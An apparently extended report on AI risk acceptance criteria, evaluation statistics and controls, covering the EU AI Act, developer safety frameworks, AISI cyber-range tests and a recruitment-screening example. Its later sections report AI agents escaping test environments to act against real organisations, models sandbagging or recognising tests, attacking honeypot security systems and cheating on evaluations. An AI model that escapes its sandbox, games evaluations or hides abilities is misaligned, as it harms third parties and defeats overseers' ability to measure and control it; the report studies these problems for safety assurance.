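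The meaning of a limit also depends on how much it covers. The US aerospace industry once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. It replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. A provider could cheat by doing the reverse and splitting one hazard into several, each with its own limit. If the screening provider allowed itself 500 wrongful rejections per hazard, it could split "gaps in employment" into gaps for childcare, illness and redundancy, and so accept 1,500. Separate criteria for the overall residual risk, such as those in prEN 18228, help to prevent this.

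A regulator can also weigh costs and benefits directly, but few have done so systematically. Maritime regulators used aviation to estimate how much benefit should outweigh one expected death, measuring the benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Developers of the most advanced AI models seldom state how much risk they accept. Instead, they use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger specified safeguards or stop a release. Koessler and colleagues contrast these with *risk thresholds*, which directly limit the probability and severity of harm. For example, a capability threshold might be the ability to guide a science graduate through making a known chemical weapon, while a risk threshold might cap how much a model may raise the yearly probability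 of a chemical attack.

The case for capability thresholds is mainly practical. Developers can test what a model can do with much less uncertainty than they can estimate how many people it will harm. Estimating harm also requires combining developers' knowledge of their models and how people use them with governments' intelligence on hostile groups.

But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how ready society is for an attack, as well as on the model's abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 groups attempt a certain type of attack each year, and a government will accept at most one extra success per century because of AI, or 0.01 a year. A model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.02 percentage points (50 × 0.0002 = 0.01). Analysts work out which abilities would help that much, and the developer adopts them as its capability threshold.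 If the number of groups later rises to 100, the same model adds 0.02 successes a year, twice the limit, even though it has not crossed the capability threshold.

Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds in roughly this way, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. When they wrote in 2024, companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict or too lax, and the threshold for cyberattacks can allow a quite different level of risk from the one for biological weapons. But risk thresholds reward low estimates, and because the inputs are so uncertain, a company could often produce an estimate just below the limit. Koessler and colleagues would therefore let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them until estimates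 become more reliable.

Later work has mostly made the criticism more specific. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safeguards are harder to justify and adjust when developers do not tie them to concrete scenarios of harm. They also find capability thresholds poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as those to fundamental rights. The penalty for employment gaps is one such risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that the current frameworks set out what developers must do as models' abilities increase but give little guidance on who may obtain those abilities.

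Capability thresholds make sense as warnings of dangers such as biological weapons, where a lack of expertise holds most attackers back. They are incomplete as acceptance criteria unless the developer also states the level of risk they are based on.

### The developers' current tiers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie stronger security and deployment controls to capability thresholds. Google DeepMind does so in its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

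OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two tiers for each. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create unprecedented new ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that a model is High for self-improvement if it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer. It also criticises the framework for not yet specifying the responses to Critical capability. The question of how to respond became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about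 to release. OpenAI took the cautious approach of acting on that possibility without waiting for proof.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has four thresholds. For each one, the company sets out what it thinks any developer should be able to show.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What a developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
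| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the few experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Attackers do not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe |
| Misaligned AI (with aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The AI will not carry out such sabotage |
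| Automated research in key fields | Do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Even state-backed users and company insiders gain no significant help towards a catastrophe, and the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself |

The last column contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unconditionally. Much depends on the word "significantly", which the policy does not quantify. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore asks developers for strong arguments, and admits that they may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment. Anthropic is frank about the problem, but its approach leaves room for developers to decide what counts as crossing a threshold after seeing the test results, which criteria are supposed to prevent.

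The research threshold is the most exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

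Anthropic's decision depends on more than whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its leadership must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the case if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

### Rights and averages

Weighing benefits against risks is much more controversial when the harm violates somebody's rights, as the 8% rule shows. Suppose 2,000 of the 8,000 qualified applicants with gaps are carers, and the tool wrongly marks down 20% of them but only 4% of the other 6,000. That makes 640 errors (400 + 240), exactly 8% of the group, so the tool is within the limit even though one carer in five gets an unfair score. The provider could set separate limits for smaller groups, but an average over any group can hide unfairness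 to some of its members. A woman who has suffered unlawful discrimination does not lose her claim because the tool treats most people well or saves recruiters time.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) write in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that one could argue that measuring the value of a fundamental right is a contradiction. The European Commission said in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. The Act nevertheless applies its probability-and-severity definition of risk to rights as well as to health and safety. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, describes the result as a compromise between protecting rights and gaining the expected benefits of AI.

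Gasiola and colleagues think the two can be reconciled. Courts already judge how serious an interference with a right is, and sometimes give it a monetary value. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data. Where a monetary value makes no sense, assessors can still rank interferences by seriousness. Gasiola and colleagues reject expected harm as the only measure, because it gives very severe but unlikely harms a low score. They propose to judge severity first and probability afterwards, and they see this order in the Act, which bans some practices however rarely they cause harm. In their view, no benefit can outweigh the harm if a system affects the core of a right. For lesser interferences, the system's purpose and the cost of regulation also count.

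For the screening tool, this would mean first asking whether the penalty for gaps is unlawful discrimination. If it is, the provider has to remove the penalty regardless of the error rate, and the 8% rule can apply only to the ordinary mistakes that remain.

CEN-CENELEC address the objection in Annex C of prEN 18228, which covers how the protection of rights varies and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. The draft's definitions provide a basis for this. An *absolute right* allows no limits, even in a state of emergency. A *qualified right* allows interference under conditions set by law. Some rights are also *privately enforceable*, meaning that companies and individuals, as well as states, have a legal duty to protect them. The draft mentions anti-discrimination laws as one source of such duties.

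A provider therefore cannot set a tolerable rate of interference with an absolute right, so the draft's definitions support the critics on this point. For a qualified right, the provider must check the legal conditions before any percentage is relevant. This distinction is sensible, but applying it takes legal judgment that many software companies lack, and providers do not have to follow the annex because it is informative. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on interviews with providers, deployers and experts. FRA found that many people who work with high-risk systems do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically, and it names recruitment as an especially sensitive area.

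### When developers move the bar

A company that sets its own limit can also change it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, and OpenAI explained its 2025 revision when it published it. These are the main changes to thresholds and to the commitments attached to them since March 2025:

| Date | Developer | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes, and split the AI research threshold in two | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
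| April 2025 | OpenAI | Cut four tiers (Low, Medium, High, Critical) to two | To link each tier to specific commitments |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Moved persuasion out of the framework | Persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors do | A single developer cannot control the overall risk |
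| April 2026 | Anthropic | Specified that "doubling" refers to AI progress and not to researchers' productivity | Readers could take the old wording either way |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |

Some of these changes added detail or new thresholds, so not all of them point towards laxer limits. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog post, criticises both of OpenAI's changes. It concedes that the Low and Medium tiers arguably served no function, but defends them as a scale that let readers compare models. It also calls the reason for removing persuasion unconvincing. The EU's Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation, so a European regulator would probably agree with the second criticism.

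Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also included a commitment to pause. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

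Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of the AI research thresholds. It also said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. The current version of the policy drops the 2025 threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. The timing does not prove that the company changed the threshold to let a model pass. By then it had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the change corrected a flawed threshold or merely suited the company, because the company sets the threshold, judges the model and approves the change.

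The argument about competitors has some force, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But if a company's limit on its own models depends on what competitors do, the limit is no longer fixed. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, and Anthropic itself says that third parties should probably decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

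Providers of ordinary high-risk systems face the same temptation. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", where a company picks whichever interpretation of risk suits it. For example, it could collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. The screening provider could repeat its study of recruiters after a failed test, find an error rate of 12% and raise its limit to match. Some updates are legitimate, and prEN 18228 has a process for them. To tell a legitimate update from risk hacking, an auditor would need a dated record, made before the test, of the 8% rule, the data behind it and the person who approved it.

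## How evaluation requirements depend on the risk procedure

The provider of the screening tool has retrained its model. In a new test, the tool wrongly marks down 6% of qualified applicants with employment gaps, compared with 15% before. The provider's rule requires the test to show with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 8%. Whether the tool passes depends on earlier steps of the risk procedure, because they determine what the test measures, which result counts as a pass and how many cases the test needs.

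### From risk scenario to test result

The risk scenario determines what to measure. In this one, a qualified applicant with a gap gets a wrongly low score and the recruiter does not look further, so the test needs applications from qualified people with gaps. A provider that had never written the scenario down would probably have measured errors among all qualified applicants instead. If one in ten of them has a gap, the original tool's overall error rate is:

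(0.10 × 0.15) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 6%

The faulty tool would have been well below an 8% limit. A larger test would not have helped, because it would only have measured the wrong quantity more precisely.

The acceptability criterion sets the pass mark, and the confidence it demands sets the sample size. A test gives only an estimate of the tool's true error rate. A common formula for the highest plausible value, which assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the applicants the tool will score, is:

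upper bound = p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured error rate and n is the number of test cases. The value 1.645 gives 95% confidence in a one-sided test, which is the right kind here because the provider only has to rule out rates above 8%. With 6 errors in 100 cases, the upper bound is:

0.06 + 1.645 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 100) = 9.9%

With 60 errors in 1,000 cases, it is:

0.06 + 1.645 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) = 7.2%

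The measured rate is 6% both times, but only the larger test shows that the tool meets the rule. The closer the measured rate is to the limit, the more cases the provider needs:

| Measured error rate | Cases needed to show a rate below 8% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 143 |
| 6% | 382 |
| 7% | 1,762 |
| 7.5% | 7,510 |

The formula is an approximation and is too lenient in small tests. With 100 cases, it would pass a tool that made 4 errors. But a tool with a true error rate of 8% has a 9% chance of making 4 or fewer errors, and the rule allows only 5%. An exact calculation lowers the pass mark to 3 errors. A tool with a true error rate of 6% would then pass only about one test in seven, so a small test also disadvantages a provider with a good product. With 1,000 cases, the exact pass mark is 65 errors, and the same tool would pass about three times in four.

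The provider needs still more cases if smaller groups must also be within the limit. A quarter of the qualified applicants with gaps are carers, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about 250 of them. If the tool wrongly marks down 15 of the 250, the rate is again 6%, but the upper bound is 8.5%. To show that carers are also within the limit, the provider would need 382 of them, which requires a random sample of about 1,500.

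The provider also has to decide in advance how many attempts it gets. If it tests five versions that each have a true error rate of 8%, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes. Stopping a test as soon as the measured error rate falls below the limit can cause the same problem, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. A sounder rule is to stop when the estimate is precise or stable enough. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has released a tool called optstop that does this and keeps the evaluation running where uncertainty is high.

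Finally, the result returns to the risk estimate. The number of wrongful rejections among applicants with gaps falls from 960 a year to:

8,000 × 0.06 × 0.8 = 384

With the upper bound of 7.2%, it would be about 460. Both figures still assume that recruiters correct one error in five, which the new test did not measure. The errors that remain after retraining may be subtler, in which case recruiters would catch fewer of them. If they caught none, the estimate would be 480.

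### What the law requires providers to test

Three sets of European rules require or call for tests, and each depends on something that the provider's own risk procedure has to supply.

| Rule | What the provider does | What the risk procedure supplies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Tests a high-risk system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand | Risk scenarios for the metrics and acceptability criteria for the thresholds |
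| AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluates a general-purpose model with systemic risk under standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing | The list of systemic risks to test for |
| Code of Practice, quality of evaluations | Runs valid and reproducible evaluations that bring out the model's full abilities | Risk models that describe what attackers could do, and risk tiers |
| Code of Practice, outside evaluators | Has qualified independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | The risks to examine and the case for any exception |

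Under Article 9, providers test a system to identify the most suitable risk controls and to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. The 8% rule is the kind of threshold the article describes, since it combines a limit with a level of confidence. The Act leaves the limit, the metric and the number of cases to the provider. A provider could therefore set the limit at 20%, test 1,000 applications and pass, unless a regulator objected that 20% is not appropriate to the tool's purpose.

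Article 60 lets providers of some high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, test them on real people before release. The provider needs the participants' informed consent and a plan approved by the authorities, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Such a test could show how often recruiters correct the tool's errors in practice. However, applicants who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and people who need a job may not feel free to refuse.

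Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It refers to standardised protocols but does not list any, so providers of the most capable models mostly look to the Code of Practice for detail. The Code calls for evaluations with *internal validity* (the result is correct for the test setting), *external validity* (it holds outside the test setting) and reproducibility. It also calls for evaluators to put as much effort into bringing out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. Evaluators need a risk model that describes this attacker before they can tell how much effort is required.

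The Code also includes open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for abilities and behaviour that nobody predicted. Only this duty offers some protection when the first step fails, because it may add scenarios to the list, whereas a scripted test can only confirm or reject those already on it.

Providers may do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must take the added uncertainty into account when judging whether the risk is acceptable. A provider with a numerical limit like the 8% rule could do this by making the limit stricter. Without a numerical limit, it is hard to see how accounting for uncertainty would change the judgement.

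### Testing standards and guidance

Clause 8 of prEN 18228 covers testing for Article 9. It takes up only about three of the draft's 71 pages and has four parts: general requirements, the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and test monitoring and reporting. Most of its vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a set of standards for testing software. A *test plan* describes in detail the test objectives and the means and schedule for achieving them, and it belongs in the risk management file. Test monitoring checks that the testers keep to the plan. A *test completion report* summarises what they did.

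For the screening tool, the plan would name the scenario, the 8% limit, the 95% confidence level, the 1,000 applications and how the provider selects them, and the number of attempts. If the provider filed the plan before the test, an auditor could use the dated record to detect a later change to the limit. The draft's note on the completion report says only that the report may contain statistical analysis. A provider would need such analysis to show that it met a criterion with a confidence level, but could leave it out if the criterion were vaguer.

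The draft also distinguishes testing from *verification*, which means confirming with objective evidence that the system fulfils specified requirements. That evidence can come from inspections, calculations and document reviews as well as tests. If the provider's control removed employment dates from every application before scoring, an engineer could verify this in the code, but only a test would show whether the model still infers the gap from something else, such as a graduation year.

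Providers cannot yet rely on clause 8 because the draft is still at the enquiry stage. The German public enquiry ended on 11 November 2026, and publication is planned for 30 March 2027.

In the United States, the measure function of the AI RMF plays a similar role but is voluntary. The organisation tests the system, documents its test sets, metrics and tools, and records how far the results hold outside the conditions in which it developed the system. One subcategory calls for evaluating fairness and bias, and another for checking whether the tests are effective. The framework sets no sample sizes or pass marks. Its fairness language may change, since the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF.

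NIST has begun to fill in the technical detail separately. In a March 2026 update, NIST (2026) listed three documents in a new series:

- **AI 800-2**, draft guidelines on automated evaluations, meant to make them more valid, transparent and reproducible. The comment period ended on 31 March.
- **AI 800-3**, on statistical models for evaluations.
- **AI 800-4**, on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

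NIST has also published an outline for a "zero draft" on testing, a text it plans to develop with stakeholders and then hand to standards bodies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs evaluations itself. Under agreements with CAISI, developers give it access to their models before and after release, and it shares the results with them confidentially. In July 2026 NIST added a programme called the AI Technology Evaluation, which offers exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

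ISO and IEC have a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. Part 2, an overview of AI testing that builds on the 29119 software standards, came out in 2025 as a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. ISO and IEC were then still preparing other parts, including one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has a technical report, TR 103 910, with metrics for correctness, robustness, freedom from bias and security. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* describes risk-based testing, in which testers use the risks to decide what to test, as particularly suitable for machine learning.

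These documents give far more guidance on how to run a test than on what score to require. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) note that governance frameworks typically prescribe no unified set of metrics across different types of AI system, while benchmark research supplies detailed metrics with no systematic link to governance. Their framework scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of eight dimensions, with a confidence interval for each score. Anyone who needs a single total for a decision must declare and justify the weights before scoring. Some results override the rest. For example, an agent that takes unsafe actions in 20% or more of cases gets 0 for safety however well it does elsewhere. The framework still needs testing in practice, and its cut-offs have the same problem as the borrowed limits in other industries,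 because a 20% rate of unsafe actions could be trivial in one use and disastrous in another.

### How test results place a model in a tier

For the most capable models, a test result usually leads to a tier instead of a pass or fail. OpenAI had announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports how further tests settled the matter. A model reaches the Critical tier if it meets either of two conditions:

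- It finds previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develops working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model may have seen the test problems or their solutions in training (*contamination*), so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra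 belonged in its Critical tier, where it had placed no earlier model.

A company that evaluates its own model needs outside confirmation, and AISI provided some on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a *cyber range*, a simulated network for staging attacks. Most ranges contain a route that their builders planted, but Zero Energy does not. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the builders designed it like a real company network, with an analysis of likely threats and a security review, to test whether a model could find a way in by itself.

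GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs indicate a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier range, The Last Ones. AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 attempts, with an average of 22 of the 32 steps completed. Three successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

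How much that uncertainty matters depends on the criterion. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, so a single clean success may be enough to cross it. A risk estimate requires the success rate, because an attack that always works causes more harm than one that works occasionally.

AISI concludes that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, and that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April. This fits OpenAI's Critical rating, mainly its second condition, because the target was hardened and the models had to find their own way in. However, the evidence is limited. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start.

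The first condition is harder to judge. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risk, gives results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium and 39% on hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. Someone who takes "many hardened" systems to mean Elite targets could argue that Astra has not met the first condition, while OpenAI's experts could point to the browser and the operating system. More tests would not resolve this, because the threshold does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how hardened they must be. The rating stands either way, because meeting one condition is enough.

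AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. That is the right choice for testing a capability threshold, but the results cannot be used directly to estimate the risk from the public version. To estimate that risk, evaluators would also have to measure how often attackers get past the safeguards. The results did affect other people's risk estimates. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A company that had assumed only skilled human teams could break into a hardened network now has to revise its estimate of how likely a break-in is.

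### Weaknesses that a better procedure can repair

Benchmarks lose their usefulness over time. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was once the standard test of coding ability. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a September 2026 page by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A test can also stop being difficult sooner than expected. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, quotes AISI as having expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer".

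A procedure can deal with most of this by setting an expiry rule for tests, as it does for other safety equipment. OpenAI replaced a test in time when it rebuilt ExploitBench. Raza and colleagues go further by voiding a benchmark once its contamination score reaches 0.40 and recording the ability as not measured rather than as zero. The screening provider has a similar problem on a smaller scale. If it keeps adjusting its model against the same 1,000 applications, the error rate on those applications will fall faster than the rate among real applicants, so it should keep a fresh set that the developers never see.

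Labelling errors in the test data matter just as much when a tool is near a limit. Suppose the panel that prepared the 1,000 test applications mistakenly labelled 20 unqualified people as qualified. The tool rightly gives them low scores, but the test counts these as 20 extra errors, which raises the measured error rate from 6% to 8% and fails a tool that should pass. The opposite mistake could let a bad tool pass. Having a second panel check a sample of the labels would cost little compared with the retraining.

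An average can also hide inconsistency. The screening tool's 6% error rate could mean that it always marks down the same 6% of applications, or that it marks down any application now and then, depending on how the applicant words it.

Article 9 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, so the provider has reason to check whether the tool's errors change with the wording of an application. It could submit each application in five versions with small changes of wording, and count an error if any version gets a wrongly low score. If the errors always fell on the same applications, the error rate would stay at 6%. If they were independent from one version to the next, it would rise to 27% (1 − 0.94⁵), and the tool would fail under the 8% rule. The rule does not specify whether to count errors across all five versions or on a single version, but the provider can settle this before the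 test.

Evaluators usually cap how much computing an AI agent may use on a task, and this cap is another hidden choice. AISI found that raising it changes the measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks an agent can solve and how fast the field seems to advance. A low cap can therefore keep a model below a capability threshold that it would cross with more computing. The cap should be based on the risk scenario. If the scenario is an attack by a well-funded group, the test should allow as much computing as such a group could afford. Thesis9 reports that the quickest successful run on Zero Energy cost an estimated $50, which even an amateur could pay.

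Tests of dangerous abilities are also hazardous. In 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI then changed its testing security. Agents running another cyber evaluation, ExploitGym, compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. An organisation that applied its own risk procedure to its tests would have to list an agent leaving the test environment as a risk scenario and specify controls for it.

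### Weaknesses that need better measurement

Evaluations would still have some faults even if the provider followed every step well. The most serious is that a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. It could hide an ability that would lead to restrictions (*sandbagging*), or avoid misconduct it would engage in elsewhere.

Models can gather the clues they would need to work out where they are running. In April 2026, AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed-off environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that a model does not know where it is, although this does not prove that the agent would have changed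 its behaviour.

The problem affects good results most. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which give a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests that simulated the benchmark environment, and Astra never did. Better alignment is the most natural explanation, and the one OpenAI gives, but Astra could also have achieved this result by recognising the honeypots. A bad score on such a test is still informative.

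The 95% confidence level in the screening rule accounts only for sampling error. If a model behaves differently in tests than in use, even a test with a million cases would give a precise estimate of the wrong rate. To correct for this, evaluators would need to know how often models recognise a test and how much their behaviour then changes, but there is no established way to measure either. Researchers are working on this, and AISI, for example, has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Until such methods have known error rates, a standard can require evaluators to look for the problem but cannot specify how much to adjust the result.

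Cheating is a related fault but easier to see. AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and NIST has published research on how AI agents try to cheat. A model that finds the answer online instead of breaking into the target gets credit for an ability it may not have. A test plan can require evaluators to read the records of each run, which catches some cheating. But the records of long runs are too large for people to read in full, so evaluators increasingly depend on software to select what to read, and that software can also miss cheating.

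These tests are also limited in their realism. In an earlier comparison of models, AISI noted that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alarms. Adding them would help, but no single simulated network represents the thousands of different ones that attackers face. Ranges without defences tend to overstate risk, whereas tests of defences tend to understate it. According to NIST, CAISI has found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model withstands attackers who adapt, because a fixed list of attacks does not change in response to the defence.

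These problems affect the developer of a general-purpose model more than the screening provider. A simple scoring model cannot detect that it is being tested, and the screening provider can draw its test cases from the same kind of applications that the tool will process in use. Most of the screening provider's difficulties come from scenarios, limits, labels and sample sizes, which a good procedure can fix. The general-purpose developer depends much more on measurement methods that do not exist yet. If the screening provider built its next version on a general-purpose model, it would take on some of this uncertainty.

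## Risk controls, the release decision and monitoring after release

The retrained screening tool meets the 8% rule, but it would still cause about 384 wrongful rejections a year among qualified applicants with employment gaps. The provider has to decide how to reduce that number further, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and how to find out if its estimate was wrong.

### The order of controls

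Article 9 of the AI Act ranks risk controls. The provider must first eliminate or reduce a risk through the design of the system, as far as technically feasible. It then adds protective measures against whatever it could not eliminate. Finally, it gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Clause 9 of prEN 18228, the draft standard from CEN-CENELEC, opens with a "hierarchy of risk control". For the kettle, a shorter cord would come first, then a locking lid, then a line in the instructions.

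The design change for the screening tool is the retraining that cut its error rate for people with gaps from 15% to 6%. The protective measure is a second look, in which another recruiter rereads every application with a low score before the employer rejects it. Suppose that recruiters then correct half of the tool's errors instead of one in five. The number of wrongful rejections falls in two steps:

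Before any control: 8,000 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 960 a year

After retraining: 8,000 × 0.06 × 0.8 = 384 a year

After retraining and the second look: 8,000 × 0.06 × 0.5 = 240 a year

The provider also explains in the instructions that the tool still makes mistakes about people with gaps, and offers recruiters an hour of training. It doesn't lower its risk estimate any further for these measures because it has no evidence of how many recruiters would act on the advice.

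Controls lower in the order depend more on what people do. The table shows how many wrongful rejections there would have been each year if the provider had relied on the second look alone, and what would happen if recruiters later stopped checking.

| Controls | Second look works | Recruiters stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| Second look only | 600 | 1,200 |
| Retraining and second look | 240 | 480 |

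The 8% rule ignores recruiters' corrections, so it also pushes the provider towards a design change.

The phrase "as far as technically feasible" does not mention cost, so taken literally it is stricter than the ALARP principle, which lets a company stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and "reasonably" probably allows the provider to consider cost.

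The order is harder to follow for a general-purpose AI model, because its developer cannot reliably remove an unwanted behaviour by training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. The company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release. Most of these safeguards are protective measures, which have to provide much of the risk reduction that Article 9 would seek through design.

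### Controls that create new risks

A control can cause harm of its own. The provider estimated earlier that a retraining had a 45% chance of producing a model that penalises part-time work, which would cause 900 wrongful rejections. It therefore has to test the new model for this fault as well as for the old one. Suppose the test catches the fault nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm, and the model passes. The probability that the model has the fault anyway is:

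(0.45 × 0.1) / (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55) = 7.6%

A less obvious side effect of the second look is that it can increase wrongful rejections among applicants without gaps. Suppose an employer makes time to reread low-scored applications that show a gap by cutting back its ordinary checks. If one in ten qualified applicants has a gap, 72,000 do not, and the tool wrongly marks down 5% of them, or 3,600. If recruiters used to correct one in five of these errors and now correct one in ten, wrongful rejections in this group rise from 2,880 to 3,240. The second look prevents 144 wrongful rejections among applicants with gaps (384 − 240) but causes 360 among those without. A provider that measured only applicants with gaps would report an improvement even though total wrongful rejections had risen.

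The provider must also verify that each control is carried out and that it works. It can confirm from the software's logs that a second recruiter opened every low-scored application. To find out whether the second look works, it could plant 200 applications that it knows the tool has wrongly marked down and count how many the recruiters correct. If they correct 100, the measured rate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 44%, using the same formula and confidence level as for the tool's error rate. At 44%, there would be 268 wrongful rejections instead of 240. Recruiters who know about the planted applications may also read more carefully than usual, so the provider would do better to repeat the check unannounced.

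### Residual risks, singly and together

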